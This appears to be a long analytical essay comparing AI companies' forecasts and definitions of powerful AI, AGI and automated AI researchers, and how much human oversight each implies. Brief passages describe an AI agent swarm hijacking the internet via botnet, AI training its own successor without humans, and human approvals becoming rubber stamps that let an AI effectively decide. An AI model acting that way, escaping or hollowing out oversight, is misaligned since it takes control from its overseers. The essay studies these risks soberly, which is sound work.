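| June 2026 | Amodei | "likely", if scaling laws continue | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Over 50%, on that condition |

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei predicted AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work that people do. He put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". The shortest period he named, two years, runs to March 2027, about when Anthropic's window closes, so his probability for that window was presumably well below the figure he gave for the whole period. The statement on Anthropic's website that month therefore sounded more confident about early 2027 than he did.

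In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away or considerably further out. He based his confidence on scaling laws, the observation that AI gets predictably better at nearly every cognitive skill as companies add computing power and training. He said he had already written the one-to-two-year estimate in 2024. Counting from January 2026 instead of October 2024 moves the end of that range from October 2026 to January 2028.

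Amodei called the chance of powerful AI within one to two years "decent", but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his "strong belief" that the world would face a country of geniuses "within a year or two". Anthropic had made much the same change on its website ten months earlier.

In his June forecast, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer", but he did not say how likely they were to continue. For example, if he gave the laws an 80% chance of continuing, and powerful AI a 70% chance if they did, the probability of both would be 56%. If the scaling laws broke down in early 2027, the forecast would not be wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

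Amodei's forecasts have been fairly consistent. The period he implied in June 2026 falls within the two to four years he gave in March 2025. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, that will count against Anthropic's announcement, but only slightly against what Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations. He is still partly responsible for the announcement, since he runs Anthropic and it cited him as its authority.

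In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A swarm could do this with great hacking skill and no ability to run a biology laboratory, so his warning does not set a new date for powerful AI. He also wanted the industry to slow down, and thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk.

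Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

These proposals make the forecast harder to score, because Anthropic is now trying to slow down what it predicted. If powerful AI arrives late, some people will conclude that the forecast was wrong and others that the slowdown worked. Anthropic could have avoided this by adding "unless AI companies deliberately slow down" to its 2025 forecast, though few people would have thought to do so then.

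### Jack Clark's forecast

In May 2026, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, estimated the chance that an AI system will train a more powerful successor with "no-human-involved". In his newsletter, Import AI, he put it at roughly 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Axios reported the 2028 figure as "60%+".

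Clark's event and powerful AI could each happen without the other, so this is not Anthropic's new date for powerful AI. An AI might be excellent at designing and training language models, but still write dull novels and know less about immunology than a good immunologist. Powerful AI could also exist at a company where people had to approve every training run, in which case Clark's event would not have happened, even if the AI could do the work alone. The speed limits that Amodei proposed in November could have this effect.

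The two events are still related. Millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than any Nobel Prize winner at programming, mathematics and engineering should be able to train a successor, if people let them and there are enough chips. So it would be hard to give Clark's event only a 30% chance by 2027 and still expect powerful AI by early 2027, unless you thought that companies would hold it back or that training the successor would take a long time. Clark was writing for himself, not Anthropic, but his numbers fit poorly with Anthropic's statement that "we expect" powerful AI by then.

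They fit better with Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation autonomously. That is very nearly the event Clark had in mind. In June, Clark and Marina Favaro published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of the company's AI development Claude was doing. According to Scientific American, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet".

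Clark's forecast has a deadline, a probability and a fairly clear event, so it will be much easier to score than Anthropic's. The main difficulty is deciding what "no-human-involved" rules out. Building the data center and paying for the electricity presumably don't count as involvement. It is less clear whether a person would be involved if they restarted a crashed machine during training or chose the successor's size.

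### Would AI write 90% of the code?

In March 2025, in an answer about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" by some time between June and September 2025. He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" by March 2026.

Amodei immediately qualified this by saying that a programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. As long as people had to do these things, he expected AI to make programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over these tasks too, but he gave no date, so he was not predicting that programmers would be gone by September.

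The biggest dispute over Amodei's forecast is about whose code he meant. He spoke of "the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, which most people would take to mean code everywhere, and Redwood Research judged that the forecast had not come true. His later statements were about a smaller group. In January 2026, he wrote that AI was writing "all or almost all of the code for some people", including engineers at Anthropic, and in June that it was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". Both statements could be true even if the original forecast was false, because AI companies employ very few of the world's programmers.

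In January, Amodei also noted that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing, managing files and computing resources, and improving products over time. He had made a similar point when he made the forecast, so this doesn't seem to be an excuse he came up with later.

Even within Anthropic, AI's share of the coding depends on what one counts. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. As of May, Claude had written "more than 80%" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI's share probably didn't fall between January and May. The May figure counts only code that engineers have accepted into the main codebase, which excludes quick scripts and abandoned experiments, and AI may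 write a larger share of those.

Anthropic also wrote in its report that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had, on average, from 2021 to 2025. Some press coverage misstated the comparison period, which Fortune (2026) gave as "before 2025" and The Next Web gave as 2024.

Taken together, the two figures show that a high AI share of code doesn't have to mean people are writing less of it. Suppose an engineer used to ship 100 lines of code and now ships 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, the engineer still writes 160, which is more than before. The real number is somewhat lower, because Claude's share was above 80%, and one Anthropic engineer had not written a line in five months. In this example, Claude's share could rise from 80% to 90% without the engineer writing less, if Claude wrote a little over twice as much.

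Taken literally, Amodei's forecast was too early. Eight months after the later of his two dates for 90%, Claude's share of merged code was still only "more than 80%" at Anthropic, which had every reason to use Claude as much as it could. His forecast for "essentially all of the code" was also too early, though he had hedged it with "may". But he was right that a very large change was coming. Claude's share was in the low single digits when Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been much further off.

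## Google DeepMind's definitions of AGI

OpenAI has set a date for an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic's Jack Clark has given odds on AI training its own successor. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a dated forecast of either, though its leaders do discuss the subject. In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI, with an opening essay that warned of losing control of "future self-improving systems" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The company's Frontier Safety Framework also covers AI that could greatly speed up AI R&D, but it contains no forecast of when such AI will arrive.

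Hassabis and Legg have predicted when AGI will arrive, and Hassabis's test for it is whether a system can make a scientific discovery. They usually give their dates in interviews, so these are personal forecasts. Even the essays of the DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis and Legg help to direct, carry a notice that they are not "Google's official view".

### Everything a brain can do

Hassabis told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that his definition of AGI "has never changed," according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He had stressed that he meant "all" of them in an interview at Davos the month before, according to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

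Hassabis usually justifies such a high bar by appealing to the brain, the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. Nobody knows which of the brain's abilities make it general, so a system with most of them could still lack the one that matters, and its developers might not notice until it met a problem that needed that ability. Requiring all of the brain's abilities would avoid this risk.

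He also thinks a lower bar for AGI would mislead people, given the limits of today's AI. At the summit he called AI systems impressive but inconsistent, since they sometimes fail at simple mathematics. At Davos he compared their memory to a goldfish's, because a model can look up information online but forgets it by the next session. He thought AI still needed breakthroughs in continual learning, efficient handling of long inputs and long-term planning. He also warned against using AGI as a marketing term, in an interview that was partly a criticism of OpenAI.

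That argument resumed in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reported. He did not think Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

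Hassabis's definition, like Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, is so demanding that it gives poor warning of RSI. An AI could do all of a company's AI R&D and still not meet the definition because it couldn't follow the plot of a film.

It is also unclear what counts as one system. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model. If a thousand agents had every human ability between them, but no single agent had them all, Hassabis's definition would not settle whether AGI had arrived.

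### The Einstein test

Hassabis's definition has no pass mark, but at the summit he proposed a test that could supply one. Researchers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said.

The AI would not start from nothing. By 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein himself had noticed that a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration, and in 1911 he used this idea to predict that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The AI would still have to find the equation that relates gravity to the curvature of space and time:

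$$R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac{1}{2}R\,g_{\mu\nu}=\frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side of the equation describes the curvature, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. The equation doubles the predicted bending of starlight to about 1.7 arcseconds. Predicting that number would be a good test, because astronomers first measured the effect in 1919 and an AI could not have copied the answer from older texts. The drift of Mercury's orbit would be a weaker test, because the AI would already know the right answer and could adjust a bad theory until it fitted.

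At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis described a different version of the test, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*. In this version, the AI gets only physics from before 1905 and has to come up with special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of how space and time look to people moving at different steady speeds. Hassabis said current systems "clearly can't" do this.

Special relativity would probably be easier for an AI to arrive at, but its answer would be harder to grade. Hendrik Lorentz had published the theory's central equations by 1904, so an AI could repeat them from its training text. Einstein's contribution was to derive them from two simple assumptions, without the ether, the invisible substance that physicists thought carried light. An examiner would therefore have to judge the AI's reasoning as well as its formulas.

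Both versions fit Hassabis's definition only loosely. Almost every person who has ever lived would fail them, so he is evidently asking AI to match the full range of what any human has managed. At Davos he mentioned Picasso and Mozart as well as Einstein. But an AI could pass and still lack abilities that most people have. Calling an AI AGI because it passed assumes that any system able to make Einstein's leap would also have the other abilities.

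### Trying to run it

The test doesn't work on Gemini or any other leading model, because relativity appears thousands of times in their training data. A tester has to train a new model on old text, and there isn't much of it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train a model called TypewriterLM. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion, nearly 280 times as much. A clean pass would be strong evidence of ability, but a model trained on old text might fail to find general relativity simply because it had too little data to become good at physics, so a failure would be weak evidence that AI can't do it.

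Later knowledge also leaks into the training data. Nick Levine, an independent computer scientist, and his colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Historical documents often have the wrong date, and scanning introduces more mix-ups, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in Nature. One misdated encyclopedia article could spoil the result of the Einstein test.

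Luo and colleagues filtered their text by date and built a set of 2,344 historical events to test the model's knowledge and check whether any of it came from after the cutoff date. Modern ideas can also leak in less obviously when developers teach a model to answer questions, because they normally use modern examples. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues restricted the answers in this stage to vocabulary found in the historical documents.

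Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt at the test with a model called Machina Mirabilis. The model is tiny by current standards, with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1900 and filtered out any mention of Einstein, relativity or quantum mechanics, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. He then described observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them.

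张 recounts that it mostly failed. It produced sentences that sounded like nineteenth-century physics but didn't connect the observations to each other. Its best suggestion was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets.

Even a better answer would have been hard to credit entirely to the model, because Hla gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which is a large hint about general relativity. Singling out the photoelectric effect is also a hint, because physics in 1900 had many unexplained observations and nobody knew which ones would overturn it. The answers are also hard to mark with hindsight. "Independent pulses" looks impressive to someone who already knows about light packets, but a physicist in 1900 might have passed over it. If a model produces a thousand answers and a modern physicist picks the best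 one, the physicist has supplied some of the insight. Scoring only the first answer, or asking for a number like 1.7 arcseconds, would reduce this problem.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks larger language models would fail as well. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he points out that Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by spotting patterns in data. Einstein could not have deduced the theory's starting assumptions either, because deduction needs assumptions to start from. Zahavy concludes that Einstein used a third kind of reasoning, abduction, which means proposing a new explanation. He thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap this requires, though they could plausibly work out the consequences once someone gave them Einstein's assumptions.

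An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gives this view some support. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would recover the law of gravity. The model learned from the data but came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, a result that is harder for Zahavy to explain. Mullainathan regarded it as a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though he added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. Zahavy could reply that a proof is deduction, which he already accepts AI can do. But nobody has shown where small abstractions end and Einstein's kind of leap begins, so calling AI "structurally incapable" of that leap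 is too strong. Hassabis would not count the proof as a pass either, since he said at Davos that AI would have to propose groundbreaking conjectures as well as settle them.

### Minimal AGI

Legg sets a much lower bar with what he calls Minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. It would need to do things most people can do, such as learn a card game from a friend, remember last week's conversation and notice when someone is upset, but not original physics, which few people can do.

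An AI system can know more than any person without being AGI. In Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, released in December 2025, Legg described AI as superhuman in language and general knowledge but fragile in reasoning, continual learning and visual understanding. He gave Minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade.

Legg repeated the 50% figure in September 2026. Digg reported that on 25 November he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. How much he changed his mind depends on what "by 2028" meant in his earlier forecast. If it meant before 2028 began, his estimate rose by 15 percentage points. If it meant by the end of 2028, he also moved the deadline a year closer, which is a much bigger change.

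Google DeepMind's founders can define AGI differently and forecast different dates for it without contradicting each other, and Legg uses both definitions himself. Any system that meets Hassabis's definition also meets Legg's lower standard, Minimal AGI, so Minimal AGI must come first or at the same time. In December 2025, Legg's forecasts allowed for a gap of several years between the two. Hassabis has since moved his date for the higher standard to as early as late 2028. If both men are right, AI could go from matching a typical person to matching Einstein within a year or two. That would be a remarkable jump, but it might happen if Minimal AGI greatly sped up AI R&D.

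### Hassabis's moving date

Hassabis's forecasts moved closer during 2026. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces them from April to October, when he told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Together with the Davos, New Delhi and Google conference remarks, the record looks like this:

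| 2026 | Occasion | Forecast | Period implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Davos | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| February | New Delhi summit | Probably after 2030 | 2031 or later |
| April | Interview | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| May | Google conference | "around 2030, plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| June | Stanford business school | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, give or take one |
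| October | Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Some of these statements were evidently loose, since the February and April forecasts, taken literally, agree only if AGI arrives in the first few months of 2031. But the overall movement is too large to explain by careless phrasing. Part of the change is just time passing, as "three to five years" in June should have become roughly "two and a half to four and a half" by October. Hassabis shortened his range by more than that, moving its start date about eight months earlier and its end date about 20 months earlier.

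Hassabis did not change his wording for AGI, whereas OpenAI weakened its definition of a research intern as the deadline approached. In October he still described AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. His company's wording became stricter, if anything. Google (2025) defined AGI in April 2025 as AI at least as capable as people at "most cognitive tasks", while the DeepMind Institute's opening essay in September 2026 required all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The only sign of an easier goal is the special relativity test in May, but accounts of the October interview mention general relativity again.

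But a definition without a pass mark can become easier to meet even if its wording stays the same, because its author can judge more leniently. Hassabis could best guard against this by explaining which of the gaps he listed at Davos have closed. The opening essay, which he co-wrote, acknowledged that AI still failed at some basic tasks and added only that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon".

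澎湃新闻 links the October forecast partly to Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-discovery company, which raised $2.1 billion in May. Isomorphic reported that, on the hardest cases, its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier model of how proteins interact with other molecules. The result is impressive, but it concerns one specialized skill and is poor evidence about the full range of human abilities.

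### Two ways to measure progress

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed two schemes that could give these definitions pass marks. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, published the first, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023. It rates a system's performance and its independence on separate scales:

| Level | Performance | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A person does everything |
| 1 | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Tool: a person is in control and hands over routine parts |
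| 2 | Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult | Consultant: the AI does substantial work when a person asks |
| 3 | Expert: better than 90% of skilled adults | Collaborator: the person and the AI work as equals |
| 4 | Virtuoso: better than 99% of skilled adults | Expert: the AI leads and a person gives guidance |
| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Agent: the AI works alone |

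A system gets one rating on each scale, and the two ratings can differ. For example, an AI might diagnose better than 99% of doctors, but a hospital could use it only as a consultant because it wants a doctor to make every decision. A general system has to reach a performance level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its 2023 competitors as "Emerging". They left the list of tasks for later work, and without it two examiners could give the same AI different ratings.

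Google DeepMind's second scheme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), divides intelligence into ten abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. For each ability, testers would give the same tasks to the AI and a representative sample of adults, then see where the AI's results rank among the adults'. When it published the scheme, the company opened a public competition to design tests for five of the abilities, including learning and attention, because good tests for those five were lacking.

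The result would be a profile of ten scores, which suits a definition that requires "all" human abilities. An AI that beat 99% of people on nine abilities but only 10% on memory would average about 90%, yet its memory score alone would rule it out as AGI in Hassabis's sense. The scheme is less suited to his Einstein test, because the best person in a sample of 1,000 adults is unlikely to be an Einstein. An AI could beat everyone in the sample at reasoning and still be far from producing a new theory of gravity.

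Neither scheme appears to have been part of a dated forecast. Google DeepMind listed *Levels of AGI* as further reading for Legg's podcast, but Minimal AGI does not match any of its levels. Minimal AGI requires more than "Emerging", which compares AI with unskilled people, and probably less than "Competent". For translation, for example, "Competent" means matching the median translator rather than the median adult. The ten-ability scheme would suit Legg better, since he could define Minimal AGI as scoring at least as well as the median adult on all ten abilities.

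## How much independence each definition implies

Legg and Hassabis define AGI by what an AI can do, without saying what people would do while it worked. OpenAI and Anthropic mention people only in short phrases such as "under human direction" and "asking for clarification as necessary". In a research project, independence depends on who chooses the problem, who plans the work, how long the AI works unattended, who judges the result, and who controls the money and computing power.

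| | Research intern | Automated AI researcher | Powerful AI | Minimal AGI | Hassabis's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | A person | People set the goals; who picks the projects is not stated | A person gives it tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who plans the work? | Not stated | Mostly the AI (implied) | The AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| How long does it work unattended? | Not stated | Not stated | Hours, days or weeks, with questions as needed | Not stated | Not stated |
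| Who judges the result? | Not stated (people do in practice) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who controls money and computing? | Not stated (people do in practice) | Not stated | Not stated, though it can order materials | Not stated | Not stated |

The words "in practice" refer to OpenAI's September post, which reported that staff still choose which ideas and results to follow up and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. This describes how the company worked at the time and isn't part of the definition, so OpenAI could let its agents judge each other's results and still call them research interns.

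As with METR's time horizons, OpenAI's "a few days" measures a person's working time, not how long the AI works unattended. An agent can go unattended for a long time without doing much. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that ran for more than 20 hours without human intervention. A screenshot in the paper shows an agent more than eight hours into one session, idle while six training runs continue. According to Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Pachocki thought in March that models were getting close to "working indefinitely in a coherent way". But neither of OpenAI's definitions specifies any length of unattended time.

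Choosing the problem is less simple than the table makes it look. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates choosing a research area, choosing a specific question, and choosing which results to report. Fujimura set the area in a sentence or two, let an AI agent choose the question, and reported every run. In five consecutive runs, the agent went from choosing a question to writing a revised paper without research advice from a person.

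The sentence or two describing the area seems to have strongly influenced which problems the agent proposed. In a development run with the field set to computer science, none of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned a societal problem. Fujimura then replaced the field with a hint about societal problems and open data, and 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned one. The agent's chosen study moved from computer caches to industrial chemicals in drinking water. Other instructions also changed between the two runs, so this was not a controlled experiment. But it suggests that an AI that "chooses its own problems" may be choosing from a narrow range set by a person.

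### Six phases of AI R&D

A person may also be closely involved in one part of a project and absent from another. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than 60 tasks. The O\*NET in the title is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. Its closest match to an AI researcher is a computer and information research scientist. The first task listed for that occupation, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly anything an AI company does.

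Epoch AI's tasks are much narrower. Its "run" phase, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping AI services reliable for users. Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). It considers these ratings quite subjective, but the list of tasks at least makes it harder to mistake progress in writing code for progress in research as a whole.

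Take an invented project. A company trains language models on web pages and uses a filter to remove bad ones. Someone proposes a new filter that favors pages that explain things over pages that only list facts. To find out whether it produces a better model, people or AI systems have to get through all six phases:

| Phase | Work on the filter project |
|---|---|
| Decide | Pick this idea over a dozen others and set aside chips for six small training runs |
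| Design | Plan to train three small models with each filter, give all six the same amount of text, and fix in advance which tests count |
| Build | Write the filter, produce the two sets of pages, and remove any page that contains the test questions |
| Run | Start the six training runs, watch for faults and restart any run that crashes |
| Analyze | Work out whether the filter caused the difference in scores, and whether it did any harm |
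| Communicate | Report the result, including the drawbacks, and recommend whether to use the filter in the next large model |

Suppose the three models trained with the old filter answer 40.8%, 41.0% and 41.2% of science questions correctly, and the three trained with the new filter answer 42.6%, 42.7% and 43.1%. The average gain is 1.8 points. Models trained with the same filter differ by at most 0.5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain.

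But the new filter also threw out a lot of informal writing, and the models scored three points lower on casual conversation. Whether the filter "improves" the model depends on what the company wants the model for. The project is back in the "decide" phase, this time for a training run that might cost tens of millions of dollars.

### What is left for a person to do

With a **research intern**, a person has to come up with the filter, or at least pick it. How much else the person does depends on how one reads "well-defined". On a narrow reading, the researcher also specifies the size of the models, the amount of text and the tests, and the AI writes the code, runs the training and returns six scores. On a broad reading, "find out whether this filter improves the model" is already well-defined, so the AI also designs the experiment and interprets the scores. This gives the AI much more responsibility.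 If it forgot to give all six models the same amount of text, it could report a convincing improvement that had nothing to do with the filter.

Zimmer and colleagues' system is close to the broad reading. The researcher supplies a question, the tools and data, and any earlier work. The agent asks about the scope and how to measure success, then writes a plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent runs one experiment after another and keeps a report that the researcher reads from time to time. Zimmer and colleagues warn that the agent can pursue an unproductive direction for too long, and that the researcher still has to check whether the results are correct and original.

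With an **automated AI researcher**, the person might ask only for better training data. The AI would think of the filter, along with 30 other ideas, drop the ones that failed and recommend what to do. OpenAI wants this system to enable "iterative improvements", which could mean that the AI itself puts the filter into the next large model, or that it waits for a person to approve it.

Judging the result could also become very hard. OpenAI expects the 2028 system to handle problems "too large or complex for humans to cope with", as Heaven put it. If the AI recommended 400 changes to the training data that worked only in combination, a supervisor could confirm that the scores had gone up but might not know why. Readers would disagree about whether this counts as human supervision or as trusting the AI.

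**Powerful AI** would do much the same work, and would ask when it wasn't sure what people wanted, such as whether casual conversation mattered as much as science. Amodei wrote that it "can be given tasks", which could mean that a person always assigns the filter project, or only that a person can. The second reading leaves room for an AI that thinks of the project unprompted, which should be easy for something smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Its power to order materials doesn't establish how much money it controls, because an office assistant with a $500 limit can order materials too.

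**Minimal AGI** might be of little use here. A typical person could read web pages and mark the ones that explain something, but could not write the filter or design the experiment. A typical person could learn much of this in a few years, though. If Legg's standard includes the ability to learn a profession, a Minimal AGI might start by marking pages and eventually run the project.

**Hassabis's AGI** would have to be able to carry out all six phases, because some people can. He has not said whether it would be allowed to do so.

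### Ability and permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. Developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. An AI may be able to complete the whole filter project alone while its developer allows it to do only part of the work. Developers can also leave a weak agent running unattended if its task is as simple as doing sums.

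OpenAI's phrase "under human supervision" could therefore apply to a very strong system. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave a reason to supervise such a system, writing that no AI lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

A more capable model can be given less freedom. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. If OpenAI treats the automated AI researcher the same way, a stronger version could have less freedom than today's research intern.

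This makes it hard for outsiders to judge an AI's ability by watching how a company uses it. Feng and colleagues propose a more direct test called an assisted evaluation. Testers first give the agent a set of tasks with no help. If it misses the pass mark, they repeat the tests with someone who can approve or reject its requests, then with someone who also gives advice, and keep adding help until it passes. The result is the least help the agent needs to pass.

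Suppose the testers use 20 projects like the filter test and set the pass mark at 80%, or 16 projects. The agent completes 9 alone, 11 with approvals, and 17 when a researcher also answers its questions. It needs advice to pass, but it does not need anyone to share the work. If its developer still has a researcher do half of each project, the developer is permitting the agent to do less than it can.

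Permission can also be a formality. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none. If the AI prepares the large training run with the new filter, and a manager who receives 200 such requests a day clicks "yes", the company can truthfully report that a person made the decision, although the AI effectively made it.

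How much money and computing an AI can use is almost purely a matter of permission, since a company can raise its budget in a minute without making it any smarter. Fujimura's agent could choose any question within its area, but it had only 12 hours to produce a draft and $20 to spend on advice from another AI model. If an AI company gave the same agent 10,000 chips, the agent would be no better at choosing questions, but its choice could do far more good or harm.

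### Is an AI that takes direction just a tool?

Some people think an AI working under human direction is only a tool, and that "intern" is a flattering name. Cawley, for example, called OpenAI's system a "tool" that performs tasks a human commissions.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives this view a firmer basis. King's team built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and revised its beliefs. King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. He thinks an AI scientist has to complete the whole loop of starting from what is known, asking questions, forming hypotheses, running experiments and updating its beliefs. He writes that a break anywhere in the loop returns the system to "the status of a tool". If a person thinks of the filter, reads the scores and chooses the next experiment, the loop is broken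 in at least two places.

An agent can still complete the loop from a result to a new hypothesis and a new experiment within a task that a person assigned. For example, it might find that the conversation scores have fallen, hypothesize that the filter is too strict, and write and test a milder version. A script that trains six models and prints their scores does not do this. OpenAI's definition of a research intern covers the agent, but on its narrowest reading it could also cover something not much better than the script.

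The "tool" view therefore fits the weakest system that would qualify as a research intern, but it fails as a general rule. People would also give powerful AI its tasks, but it would be odd to call a country of geniuses a tool for that reason. Most human scientists also work on problems that an employer or funder chose.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, uses a scale from L0 to L4. The main dividing line on that scale is whether ordinary progress depends on people routinely checking the work.

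By that standard, it rates The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that goes from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper, as L2 as long as people have to decide whether its results are valid. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey with levels from L0 to L4, rates the same system as L4 because its results feed into its next step.

Both ratings are reasonable, but the need for checking matters more to anyone hoping to save time. A researcher who has to repeat most of the filter project to check whether the AI did it properly saves little time.

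### Where the milestones fall on published scales

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts scales of independence by whether they rate the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. *Levels of AGI*, for example, uses the agent's role. Feng and colleagues use the user's role, and have five levels:

1. **Operator:** the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
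3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the user only clears obstacles and signs off on important actions.
5. **Observer:** the user can watch the agent or switch it off, but nothing else.

King's scale is specific to science and runs from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the AI does one limited task and people interpret the result. At Level 2, it combines several tasks, but people intervene repeatedly. At Level 3, it runs experiments and learns from them within a question set by people. At Level 4, it poses its own smaller questions within a broad field, while people set the goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. At Level 5, it finds important problems by itself and needs no human intervention in the discovery process.

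The companies have not placed their milestones on either scale, so the following placings are estimates from their wording:

| Milestone | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Scientific level (King) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Collaborator to approver | 1 to 3 | Low within the range; high that it needn't reach 4 |
| Automated AI researcher | Consultant or approver | 4 | Moderate |
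| Powerful AI | Consultant or approver | 3 or 4 | Moderate |
| Minimal AGI | Cannot be placed | Cannot be placed | n/a |
| Hassabis's AGI | Cannot be placed | Able to work at 5 | High for ability; permission unknown |

The research intern allows the widest range of independence because OpenAI set no limit on how much help it can need. The automated AI researcher fits King's Level 4 well, since Pachocki wants people "in charge and setting the goals". But OpenAI's softer forecast, that AI may do "a significant fraction" of its research, could come true with many Level 3 systems.

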